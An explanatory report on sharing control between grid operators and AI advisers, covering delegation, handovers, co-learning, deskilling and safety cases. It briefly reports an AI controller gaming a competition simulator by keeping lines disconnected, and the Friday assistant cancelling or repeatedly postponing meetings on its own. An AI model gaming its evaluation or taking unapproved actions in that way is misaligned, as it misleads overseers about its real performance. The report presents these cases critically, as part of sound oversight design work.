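Operators can avoid adjusting the level of automation during an emergency by instructing the system beforehand. A delegation interface lets them set goals, limits and forbidden actions, and the software works out the details. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, compared this to a sports team's playbook, in which a short call starts a plan that everyone knows.

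An order for a grid might read as follows, with invented figures:

- Goal: keep every line in the northern district below 95% of its limit until 18:00.
- Limits: make no more than two switching actions an hour, and do not change any power station's output.
- Forbidden: do not move current to line 3 while the maintenance crew is there.
- Report back: alert the operator if no permitted action works.

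The third item would have prevented the faulty proposal to move 250 A to line 3, even though the adviser had an outdated limit for that line. The operator can give this order without knowing how the model works.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes an early system that let users forbid or require particular actions. Ten members of a Californian research group used it between June and December 2000. Each had a program called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered lunch. A user could, for example, forbid Friday from moving a meeting to lunchtime.

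If a user of this system forbids a state, the software must choose a plan with zero probability of reaching it, which rules out any earlier action that might lead there. On a grid, where any line can fail at any time, a prohibition that strict might exclude every plan. The interface would then have to show the operator which orders conflict.

### Recomputing after the operator objects

Operators often don't know what they want to forbid until they see a proposal. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for this situation that proposes a switching plan for the coming hours. The operator can confirm, edit or forbid an action, or add another, and then start a new calculation.

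The paper lists 14 constraints on switching plans, but the optimisation can directly include only four, such as current limits and planned outages. The other ten include staff availability, switch wear and the order of the switching steps. Experienced operators know a good deal about these, so their feedback supplies information that the model lacks.

For each time step, the operator chooses how much the software may change. In "static" mode, the switching plan stays fixed. In "selective" mode, the software chooses among options the operator has left open, and in "full" mode it may use any option. The software reuses most of its earlier inputs and repeats the slowest calculations only for the parts the operator edited, which shortens each round.

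Gardner and colleagues tried the prototype on a 120-node test grid modelled on Germany's expected grid in 2037. For a 12-hour period, the first plan reduced the value the software minimises, mainly cost, by 47.3% compared with a plan without switching. But it required 76 switching actions, more than they expect operators to accept.

The plan alternated between two grid layouts from the sixth hour on. Keeping either layout for the rest of the period raised the cost measure by at most 0.5%, so the repeated switching gained very little. The paper reports a large overall reduction in switching for slightly higher costs. It demonstrates this on one case and does not measure how a control-room crew would use the tool. The case also concerns planning hours ahead, and several rounds of review might not fit into a 15-minute deadline.

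### A transfer of authority, step by step

However carefully operators write their orders, the system will sometimes have to return a decision to them. A safe transfer has six steps:

1. **Trigger.** A condition that the company set beforehand starts the transfer. For example, the software finds no permitted action, its data are out of date, or the operator presses a button.
2. **Notice.** The system alerts a particular person and shows how much time remains.
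3. **Briefing.** The display shows the problem, any actions already under way, the options that have failed and the deadline.
4. **Acceptance.** The operator confirms taking over. Silence does not count.
5. **Confirmation.** Every relevant screen shows who now has authority and over which equipment, and the system records the time.
6. **Return.** The operator gives authority back by repeating the same steps in the other direction, once the conditions for doing so hold.

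The US Federal Aviation Administration prescribes similar steps when one air traffic controller relieves another. The incoming controller studies the position, receives a spoken briefing and states that he or she has taken responsibility. The outgoing controller then checks that nothing is missing from the briefing.

The timing of the trigger largely determines whether the transfer can work. In the overloaded-line example, the last time to decide is minute 15. Suppose that notice and briefing take 3 minutes and that the operator wants to simulate two actions at 3 minutes each. The system must start the transfer no later than:

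15 − 3 − 6 = minute 6.

If the software searched on its own until minute 11, the operator would have only one minute left after the briefing, too little to run a single simulation. Designers should therefore set a time at which the software stops searching and alerts the operator, even if it might still find an answer.

### Asking first and acting at the deadline

The company must also decide what happens if the operator does not respond. Scerri and colleagues call a step-by-step plan for this a "transfer-of-control strategy". The strategy H(5)A, for instance, gives the human five minutes to decide and then lets the software decide. A strategy can also include a step that extends the deadline, such as postponing a meeting. On a grid, the system might discharge a battery to reduce the overload and give the operator more time.

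The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decisions are, how likely the person is to respond at each moment, what waiting costs, and what it costs to buy time. If the person has until time *T* and the software then decides, the expected value is:

∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [Q_person − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q_software − W(T)].

Here *p(t)* describes how likely the person is to answer at time *t*, *Q* is the expected quality of a decision, and *W* is the penalty for waiting. The integral adds up the cases in which the person answers in time, and the last part covers those in which the software takes over.

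For the overloaded line, the calculation is much simpler because waiting does almost no harm until minute 15, after which no action can work in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operator has a 90% chance of answering in time and, if they do, a 99% chance of succeeding. The table compares a system that succeeds 97% of the time when it acts alone with one that succeeds 70% of the time.

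| Strategy | Calculation | 97% system | 70% system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait only for the operator | 0.9 × 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| Let the system act alone | The system's own success rate | 0.970 | 0.700 |
| Ask first, act at the deadline | 0.891 + 0.1 × the system's success rate | 0.988 | 0.961 |

Asking first gives the best result with either system. Misjudging the system's quality also matters much less, because the system decides only one case in ten. If the company believed the success rate was 97% and it was really 70%, the result would fall by less than three percentage points.

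**When a wrong action is worse than none.** The table treats every failure alike. But a wrong switching action could overload a second line, while doing nothing would lose only the first. Suppose that a missed deadline counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong action as a loss of 5. The expected losses are:

| Strategy | 97% system | 70% system |
|---|---|---|
| Wait only for the operator | 0.145 | 0.145 |
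| Let the system act alone | 0.150 | 1.500 |
| Ask first, act at the deadline | 0.060 | 0.195 |

With the 70% system, it is now better to let the deadline pass than to let the system act. In general, acting at the deadline is worthwhile only if the system's probability of error is below 1 when multiplied by how many times worse a wrong action is than letting the deadline pass. In this example, the system must therefore succeed more than 80% of the time. If the company is not confident of that, it should prepare a simpler fallback.

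Two assumptions in these calculations are optimistic. Operators are most likely to miss a request when several things go wrong at once, and the system may also perform worst in those cases. A system with an average success rate of 97% could therefore have a 70% success rate in the cases it has to decide alone. Operators may also respond less often once they know that the system will act anyway. If they answered only half the time, asking first with the 70% system would succeed in:

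0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 84.5% of cases.

That is worse than the 89.1% from originally waiting only for the operator. The company therefore has to keep measuring how often operators respond after it introduces the strategy.

The first version of Friday learned from its user's past choices when to ask for a decision. It then waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted on its own. One user's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit expired. Another user's Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

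The developers replaced this version with one that compared the downsides of possible sequences in advance and could not postpone the same meeting more than three times. Scerri and colleagues report that it consistently made sensible decisions about when to transfer control. Its users belonged to the group that developed it, so this is not an independent test. The underlying problem is still relevant to a control room, because a fixed time limit does not reflect how much harm a wrong decision would do.

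Their analysis also shows that giving the operator more time to answer helps most when the operator cannot answer immediately but is likely to do so later, for instance when they are on a telephone call that will end soon. Extra time adds little if the operator is about to answer anyway, and is wasted if the operator is unlikely to answer at all.

### Grid software that had to warn before it failed

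All these strategies work better if the system can predict that it is about to fail. The French company RTE and its research partners tested this ability in a 2021 competition. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results. Teams submitted agents, programs that choose actions on their own, to run a simulated grid through 24 one-week scenarios. An opponent program disconnected a line about once a day.

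An agent could raise an alarm and name one of three areas where it expected trouble. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, ideally 35 minutes before. The organisers reasoned that an operator needs time to study the problem but cannot use a warning that comes too early. An agent that failed without a valid alarm lost 200 points, and one that avoided a blackout received 100. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the other 70%.

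To discourage constant alarms, the organisers modelled the operator's attention as a budget of at most 3 points. Each alarm used 1 point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day. No operators took part, so the competition tested the timing of the warnings but not how people would respond to them.

The two best agents each avoided a blackout in 16 of the 24 scenarios. Of the eight scenarios each agent failed, the winner gave a valid warning in five and the runner-up in four. Both often named the wrong area, and some well-timed alarms were partly luck, because the agents would probably have sent more if they had not used up their attention budget. Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough.

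The organisers also tested simple alarm rules. One rule raised an alarm when a line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios for an agent that never acted, but in only 10 for an agent that used simulation to choose actions. An improved rule, which also simulated the loss of further lines, gave valid warnings in 21 scenarios for the first agent and 13 for the second. The more capable agent solved the easy problems itself, and its remaining failures were harder to predict. A company could have the same difficulty when it improves its adviser, so it should retest the warnings after every major change.

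According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), none of the 2021 winners seems to have published a paper. The 2022 competition concentrated on a low-carbon energy mix. The 2023 edition returned to warnings, but agents now had to send an alert when they might be unable to cope with a line failure in the next hour. This is a more reasonable request, since no agent can know when a random failure will occur. An operator could also use such an alert to make the grid safer before a failure.

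Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) is the winning company's own account of the results. Its agent scored 61.13 on alerts, against 48.97 and 46.55 for the next two. The runner-up scored slightly higher on running the grid and much higher on using renewable energy (98.1 against 85.1), so the alerts gave Artelys its narrow overall win. Artelys also moved its agent to a more realistic simulator, where its combined score for grid operation and renewables fell from 66.24 to 61.74 before retraining. The test left out alerts, so it is unclear whether they would have remained as reliable.

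### How handovers fail

When a system's level of autonomy can change, it can become unclear whether the operator or the system is in charge. In July 2013, the pilots of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco expected the autothrottle to maintain their speed, but after a mode change it no longer did. The aircraft slowed too much and struck a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died. In a control room, the same confusion could leave an overload unattended because the operator and the system each wait for the other to act, or it could lead both to switch equipment at the same substation. In their 2020 plans for an assistant at RTE, Marot and colleagues asked for a design that makes clear who is in charge. Companies can check for this confusion by stopping a simulation and asking each operator who controls a particular line. If the answers differ, the division of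 control is unclear.

Automation often hands control back to people when conditions exceed what its designers planned for, which is also when the situation is hardest to understand. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had to fly manually at night with unreliable speed readings. They lost control, and all 228 people on board died. A company should record how much time operators have left to act after each briefing and look closely at the shortest times, because an average can hide them.

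**Control changes hands too often.** Suppose an adaptive system takes control when a line passes 95% of its limit and returns it to the operator when the line falls below 95%. If the current varies between 94% and 96%, control could change hands every few minutes. Engineers can prevent this with two thresholds, so that the system takes control at 95% but returns it only after the line has stayed below 85% for 15 minutes. A log with many short periods of system control shows that the thresholds are too close together.

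**The system's confidence is too high.** A system that succeeds 97% of the time would average 0.6 errors in 20 decisions, and one that succeeds 70% of the time would average 6. That difference should be easy to notice, but a system that decides only one overload in ten would need 200 overloads to make 20 decisions. Companies can learn faster by recording what the system would have done in every case, including those the operator decided, and checking each proposal in a simulator.

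**Temporary authority can become permanent.** An operator may allow automatic switching during a storm and forget to withdraw the permission. The next shift then treats it as normal, and operators lose practice although nobody decided that they should. A log in which the system's authority only rises is a clear sign of this problem. The company can make each permission expire at the end of the shift unless the incoming operator renews it. The renewal should happen during the shift briefing, well before the expiry time, so that the permission does not lapse in the middle of a switching sequence.

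## Setting up learning in both directions between operators and the system

A company that records proposals, decisions and handovers could use these records to improve the system. Operators also learn, over months of use, where the system's advice is good and where it fails. Co-learning means deliberately supporting both processes.

Co-learning requires more than software that follows orders. If an operator forbids switching to line 3 this afternoon, the software obeys until the evening, but it has learned something only if it plans differently next week without a new order. It is also possible for only the software or only the operators to learn. The software could become very good at copying operators while they forget how to find actions themselves, and operators could learn a great deal from software that never changes.

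### What the system can learn from operators

The easiest way for the system to learn from operators is to use the log of their past actions. In imitation learning, a model learns to predict which action an expert would choose in a given network state. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024) trained a neural network this way. The network ran a simulated grid only slightly less well than the experts it copied, and matched them once it could simulate a few options before acting. But those experts were rule-based programs, which apply the same rules every time and use only data that the model can also see, whereas human operators disagree with each other and act on information from telephone calls.

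A model that imitates people also copies their habits. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to estimate the goal behind their choices, such as how much extra cost an operator will accept to avoid a switching action. But several goals can explain the same behaviour. If the cheapest action usually involves the least switching, an operator who always picks it might care about either cost or switching.

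Corrections are more informative than simple choices. An operator who accepts a five-step plan but removes the third step has shown where the problem lies. Developers can also ask operators to compare two workable actions. A common method gives each action a score *u* and assumes that:

P(operator chooses B over A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(u_A − u_B)).

Suppose operators chose action B over action A in 8 of 10 cases. The model scores B higher by ln(8 ÷ 2), or about 1.4. But in 6 of those cases, a maintenance crew working on line 3 ruled out action A, and the software had no record of the crew. In the other 4 cases, operators chose each action twice, so the real difference is ln(2 ÷ 2) = 0. The model has learned a preference the operators do not have, and it will keep steering them away from action A after the crew has left.

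### What operators can learn from the system

Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues (2026), in *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments*, compare an AI system that only recommends actions to a mathematics teacher who only gives the answers. Students may pick something up, but the teacher has not helped them to solve the next problem. The paper proposes building support around a cycle in which people have an experience, reflect on it, form a general rule and test the rule. For a grid operator, with invented numbers, the cycle might go like this:

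1. On a windy afternoon, the operator expects an overload on line 9, but line 7 overloads instead.
2. The system replays the afternoon and shows the operator's expectation beside the measured flows.
3. The operator suspects that line 7 overloads whenever wind output in the north exceeds 3 GW. The system finds 20 such afternoons, with an overload on 14 of them. On the other 6, a large power station in the south was off.
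4. In a simulator, the operator repeats the afternoon with the power station on and then off. Line 7 overloads only when the station is on.

The operator now has a better rule than the original guess. The last step matters because the 20 afternoons show only a correlation, and the power station might have been off for a reason that also reduced the flow on line 7.

Operators can learn the system's limits in a similar way. After each action, the display could show the current the adviser predicted beside the current sensors measured. An operator who sees large errors every time clouds pass over a solar region will know when to check more carefully. Mussi and colleagues add that operators need to understand how their decisions affect colleagues elsewhere on the network, and what their own habits and biases are. To help operators recognize those habits and biases, Hamouche and colleagues suggest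 showing them whether their predictions tend to be optimistic or pessimistic.

Most of these functions suit a quiet shift or a training day better than an overload with 15 minutes left. They are also still only proposals, which Hamouche and colleagues plan to evaluate. Research on co-learning often comes from very different settings. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) reviews 77 studies, including work on robot teachers, educational robots and simulated search and rescue. In the search-and-rescue study, by Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022), a person secretly played the AI.

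### What AI4REALNET has built and what it has only designed

AI4REALNET is the main European project on co-learning for network operators. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million, according to *AINETUS*, a presentation by the project's coordinator (Bessa, 2026). Mussi and colleagues' work and the *Conceptual Framework* both come from this project, so they describe its aims more than they test them.

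The project envisages three modes: human control with AI assistance, co-learning, and full AI control. Politecnico di Milano, one of the partners, describes the last of these as "human certified". Mussi and colleagues explain how the modes might look in each sector:

- **Power grids:** an assistant recommends remedial actions for congestion and keeps learning from the operator's feedback.
- **Railways:** in joint control, the dispatcher and the AI each propose new schedules and check the other's proposals. In the most automated version, the AI reschedules trains by itself, and supervisors adjust settings such as which trains have priority.
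- **Air traffic:** the AI shows possible sector boundaries on a map and learns from its logged interactions with supervisors. It could act only with their consent, or act alone and leave them to revise the result afterwards.

Much of the software exists. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report for the year to September 2025 on CORDIS, the European Commission's research site, lists upgraded simulators for all three sectors, a shared operator interface, and a method that lets air traffic supervisors guide a search for airspace sector boundaries. In February 2026, Bessa reported that partners had tested the separate components within the project and planned to integrate them in April on a computer at RTE.

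Full AI control has produced the clearest numerical results, though only in simulation. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller built for the project's 2026 grid competition that kept a 118-node test grid running in 189 of 208 scenarios. The controller simulates possible actions 10 minutes ahead and uses no learned decision rule.

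Part of the controller's strategy would make little sense on a real grid. As in the 2021 competition, an opponent program disconnects lines, but the opponent now calls off an attack on a region if one of its possible targets there is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps selected lines disconnected to prevent attacks. On a real grid, a storm could still damage the remaining lines, and the grid would have less capacity to cope. An experienced operator would probably object to this immediately, which is a good reason to have operators review what a system does in simulation before anyone trusts its score.

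Evidence from a working control room concerns assistance in one direction, from the system to operators. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it at TenneT. Every operator completed the 11 guided steps, some with help, and their trust averaged 69 out of 100. Three operators also rated its usability, at 92 out of 100. The test included no poor advice, so it does not show whether operators would notice poor advice.

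*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) presents a two-way version of GridOptions, designed for three situations after two sessions with TenneT operators. During an unexpected outage, the operator limits the search to one region and less than five minutes. For problems later in the day, the operator fixes the switching at one substation and asks for a new plan around it. A day ahead, the operator asks whether a plan made for one weather forecast would also work under another. These are designs for a future interface, and even a working version would let operators steer a calculation but might not learn from what they did.

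The co-learning mode as a whole therefore still lacks published results from operators. The CORDIS report describes 62 performance measures, 12 scenarios, and procedures for measuring workload and trust. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* describes two planned validation campaigns.

The AI4REALNET Human Assessment Module also raises a question of consent. It estimates an operator's stress and cognitive performance from heart signals to help set the system's level of autonomy without asking the operator. This could reduce interruptions, but it could also shift control between the operator and the system for a reason the operator cannot see. The EU AI Act also bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A company would need to establish whether stress counts as an emotion and whether its use of the module meets the safety exception.

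### Learning from a rejected recommendation

In a variation on the overloaded-line example, the adviser proposes action A, which moves current to line 3. The operator rejects it a minute later without running a simulation and orders action B. The log contains:

- the time, the model's version and the age of its data
- the state of the grid and the flows predicted for both actions
- which details the operator opened, and for how long
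- the rejection, the order for action B and the flows that followed.

The log does not contain the operator's reason, or what would have happened after action A. At least four explanations fit the same entries.

| Reason | What happened | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice | The operator saw that action A would exceed line 3's new limit | Engineers correct the source of the limit |
| Missing context | A field crew had telephoned to ask for no switching near line 3 | Operators get a way to enter temporary restrictions |
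| Habit | Both actions would work, but the operator always uses B | Nothing in the model; the operator could practise action A in a simulator |
| Distrust | The adviser was wrong last week, and the operator no longer checks its proposals | The operator sees how often the adviser has been right; the model stays the same |

Training the model to propose action A less often would be the wrong response in all four cases. Even when the advice was bad, the cause was an outdated limit, and action A may be the better choice again once the maintenance ends.

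Software can answer part of the question without the operator by simulating action A with the latest limits. If the action would have broken a limit, engineers can start by investigating that limit. If not, the system should wait until the line is safe and then ask, "Would you accept action A if the same thing happened tomorrow?" The operator could choose from these answers: "No, it is unsafe"; "Yes, today was a special case"; "Both work, but I prefer B"; or "I had no time to check." If the operator says today was a special case, the system should also ask what was different and when that will end. Developers should leave unexplained rejections out of the training data.

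Operators are unlikely to admit to acting out of habit or distrust if a manager might use the answer against them. The company should keep these answers out of performance reviews and tell operators so before collecting them.

Acceptance is also ambiguous, because an operator may accept a proposed action after checking it or because there was no time to consider alternatives. Training the model to treat both as approval reinforces its advice even when the operator did not check it. The AI Act requires developers to reduce such feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after deployment. One way is to have operators in a sample of less urgent cases record their own choice before they see the proposal.

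### Approving a model that keeps changing

If the company tests the adviser thoroughly in March and then lets it learn from operators every night, by June they are using a model that nobody has tested. The March results may still be a good guide, but a small change in the model's internal numbers can alter its advice in network conditions that no recent case has covered.

| Arrangement | What changes after approval | Main advantage | Main drawback |
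|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing | Test results still describe the model in use | It repeats known mistakes and becomes outdated as the grid changes |
| Scheduled updates | The whole model, every few months, after new tests | Engineers can correct mistakes | Each update needs testing, approval and training for operators |
| Preferences within fixed limits | Only the order of actions that have passed a separate safety check | Operators see their feedback take effect quickly | It cannot correct faults in the underlying model |

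Comparing average scores is not enough to evaluate a scheduled update. Suppose the old version fails 30 of 1,000 saved cases and the new one fails 20. The new version is better on average, but 8 of its failures might be cases that the old one handled correctly. Operators who have learned to trust the adviser in those cases will be slow to notice the errors. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) found that a more accurate AI could make people and AI perform worse together for this reason. The participants were online workers doing a simplified task, but control-room operators also form expectations about their tools. The company should show operators examples of the new failures before it installs the update.

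Learning limited to preferences could work as follows. The simulator first removes every action that would break a network limit. The software then ranks the remaining plans by their cost plus a penalty for each switching action. With invented numbers, plan X costs €10,000 and needs 6 switching actions, while plan Y costs €12,000 and needs 2. The plans are equal when the penalty is:

(€12,000 − €10,000) ÷ (6 − 2) = €500 per switching action.

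The software ranks plan X first with a penalty of €300 and plan Y first with a penalty of €700. The company could let operators' feedback move the penalty anywhere between those two values, because both plans have already passed the safety check. The range must stay fixed until engineers have tested a new one, or many small adjustments could add up to a large change. The operators also need to agree on whether to share one setting, because the ranking could change from shift to shift if each has their own.

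Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that continues to learn does not need a new conformity assessment for changes that its provider planned and documented in the first one. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly lets medical device manufacturers get advance approval for specified changes and the tests that will accompany them. A penalty with a fixed range is easy to describe in such a plan, but nightly retraining of a whole neural network is much harder because engineers cannot say beforehand what will change.

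A frozen model with adjustable preferences is therefore the easiest combination to approve, with everything else changed through scheduled updates. This approach adapts more slowly than the continuous learning that AI4REALNET envisages, but operators in a control room may handle only a few hundred overloads a year, which is too little feedback to justify retraining a large model every night.

### Keeping operators' skills

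Operators' abilities also change once they start using an adviser. Mussi and colleagues warn, as Bainbridge did in 1983, that people lose skills they no longer use, but they give no measurements. Few such measurements exist for control rooms, and the most useful evidence comes from other professions.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. The study did not test the same pilots before they became used to automation, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. Still, the result is a reason for concern in control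 rooms, because finding a remedial action is almost entirely mental work.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the performance of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after AI was introduced. Once it was introduced, the AI marked possible growths on the video during some examinations but not others. The researchers looked only at examinations without AI and counted how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

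| Examinations without AI | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | 648 | 22.4% |

The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers could not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after AI arrived, and other things changed between those periods. In the second period, doctors also did 734 examinations with AI, bringing their total to 1,382, 74% more than before. They may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier or more tired. Three months is too short to show whether the effect would grow or fade.

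The result applies most directly to tools that direct an operator's attention, such as software that highlights important alarms. An operator who gets used to the highlighting may search the alarms less carefully when the tool is down. The result applies less well to a switching adviser, because finding a remedial action involves planning, simulation and discussion with colleagues. The study suggests that even experienced professionals might get worse within months, so a company should check whether its own operators do. It should not expect them to lose a fifth of their ability, as one might infer from the Polish figures.

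**Simulator training** can replace lost practice at a modest cost. In the earlier example, automation reduced the overloads that each operator handled from 40 a year to 4. Replacing the other 36 with simulator cases of 20 minutes each would take:

36 × 20 minutes = 12 hours a year for each operator.

The sessions should include routine cases, which automation now handles, as well as rare emergencies. In some sessions, the adviser should fail halfway through so that operators practise taking over from it.

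**Scheduled manual operation** keeps skills in use on the real network. US nuclear rules already require licensed operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep their licences active. In a control room with an AI adviser, hours on shift would be a poor measure of practice, because an operator could spend them all accepting proposals. The company could instead require each operator to solve a minimum number of problems unaided, during quiet periods when there is time to correct a mistake. The adviser can keep running in the background and show its proposal only after the operator has chosen. This also gives developers a record of what operators prefer when the advice has not influenced them.

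To find out whether these measures work, the company needs to test its operators without the adviser, once before introducing it and then every six months, using new cases of similar difficulty. With eight or ten operators, one poor result may mean little, but a decline across the group over two or three tests would be a good reason to schedule more manual work.

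## Showing that the system is safe enough to connect

Before a company connects an AI system to a live network, it has to show that dangerous mistakes will be rare and that something will stop them from spreading. Engineers have done this for decades with relays, railway interlockings and reactor protection systems, but their methods only partly apply to learned models.

### Building a safety case

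A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

The main claim for the congestion adviser might be that connecting it will not make a spreading overload more likely. The company divides this claim into smaller ones it can test.

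| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser cannot propose switching equipment that is under maintenance | Tests of the software that removes such actions | Crews report their work late |
| A simulation catches any action that would overload a line | Results for hundreds of actions known to cause overloads | The adviser and the simulator share an outdated limit |
| Operators can cope if the adviser stops | Timed exercises without it | The exercises take place only on quiet days |

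The last column matters because people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had been a paperwork exercise, undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. A company can reduce this risk by paying someone outside the project to look for reasons each claim might be false.

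A safety case also needs a target. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). A level applies to a function, such as disconnecting a line before it overheats, not to a whole product.

| Level | Function needed at most once a year: how often it may fail when needed | Function in frequent or continuous use: how often it may fail dangerously |
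|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 times | Once in 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 times | Once in 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 times | Once in 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 times | Once in 100 million to 1 billion hours |

The standard recommends software design and testing methods that become stricter with each level. Many of these methods assume that engineers can trace each requirement to a piece of code, which they cannot do with a trained neural network. The 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. Newer AI standards do not yet solve this problem because, according to CISA, they mostly suit office computing.

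### Why years without a failure prove so little

A company might hope to prove the failure rate by running the system for a long time. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λn). The highest rate that would still give a 5% chance of such a clean record is:

λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. To show that a system fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, where SIL 2 begins, the company would need:

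3 × 1,000,000 = 3,000,000 hours without a failure, or about 342 years for one unit.

A manufacturer with 100 identical units in service could collect those hours in three and a half years, but most network companies have only a few control rooms. A single dangerous failure during the trial would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the network changes, so, strictly, the count restarts whenever developers retrain the model.

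### Putting a separate check behind the adviser

An AI controller that switches lines by itself would have to meet the whole target alone. An adviser can share it with a separate check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adviser proposes a dangerous action once in 10,000 hours and the check misses 1 in 100 of these. A dangerous action then gets through once in:

10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 hours.

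The company can test each part separately. The adviser must run for 30,000 hours without making a dangerous proposal, which would take one unit 3.4 years, though some of those hours can be simulated. The check must catch 300 dangerous test actions without a miss, and engineers can run those tests in a day. Operators would also reject some bad proposals, but a cautious safety case relies little on this until the company has tested how they respond.

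The multiplication works only if the adviser and the check fail independently, without sharing errors such as the outdated limit for line 3. If 5% of the adviser's dangerous proposals come from data that the check also uses, the check will miss all of those as well as 1% of the rest:

5% + (95% × 1%) ≈ 6%.

Dangerous actions would then get through about six times as often. Giving the check its own source of limits would improve safety more than moderately improving the adviser would.

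Protection relays are independent of the adviser, but they are a poor substitute for this check. A relay that disconnects an overloaded line may start the cascade the company wanted to avoid, so the check has to reject a dangerous action before anyone carries it out.

### What makes learned systems hard to test

**The number of actions.** Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, give a formula for the ways to arrange a substation where each element can connect to either of two busbars (the conductors that join lines, generators and loads). With *L* lines, *g* generators and *d* loads, the number is:

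2^(L+g+d−1) − 2^(g+d) − 1.

A substation with 4 lines, 2 generators and 1 load has 2⁶ − 2³ − 1 = 55 arrangements. Two such substations together allow 55 × 55 = 3,025 combinations. Each extra line roughly doubles a substation's arrangements, and the largest substations in the test grids have over 65,000. Engineers can test only a tiny share of a whole grid's combinations, under only some of the conditions the grid may face.

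**Unfamiliar conditions and rare events.** A model has few examples of the emergencies in which its advice would matter most. RAND, a US research organisation, warns that an AI system could make erratic decisions during a natural disaster that its training data barely covers. The training simulator can also differ from the real network. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) describes two differences in the Grid2Op simulator. Its substations have two busbars each, while real ones may have more. An agent that tests an action in advance must also rely on forecasts, so the accuracy of the test varies. Marchesini and colleagues add that engineers still disagree about how often a real switch can operate without wearing out.

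**Drift.** To notice when a model loses accuracy as the grid changes, engineers can compare predicted with measured currents after each action. Suppose that during approval the errors averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 15 A. The average of 25 errors should then vary with a standard deviation of only:

15 ÷ √25 = 3 A.

An average more than 9 A from zero is very unlikely to be chance, so the company should investigate it. CISA recommends this kind of monitoring, along with a threshold at which the company goes back to its non-AI tools. Monitoring cannot detect that the model has become worse in a grid state that has not occurred since the change.

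### How often learned controllers fail in simulation

Recent research shows fast progress on small grids but much less certainty on large ones. *RL2Grid* was built with three network companies and contains 39 standard tasks on grids with 14 to 118 substations. Marchesini and colleagues conclude that existing reinforcement learning methods struggle with these tasks. Adding two simple habits of human operators, reconnecting lines and doing nothing when the grid is healthy, improved every method they tried.

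*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) measured how much of a 28-day period each controller kept a 14-substation grid running.

| Controller | Average share of the period survived |
|---|---|
| DQN, an older learning method | 1.1% |
| No action at all | 10.5% |
| PPO, a common learning method, adjusting generation | 20.7% |
| PPO, switching lines and busbars | 40.3% |
| PPO with extra rules and tuning | 91.8% |
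| AlphaZero-style search, original reward | 92.8% |
| AlphaZero-style search, rewarded only for survival | 98.4% |

AlphaZero, a method first developed for board games, looks ahead through possible sequences of moves. The best version is much better than the others. But DQN did worse than doing nothing, so a company cannot assume that a trained controller is better than none.

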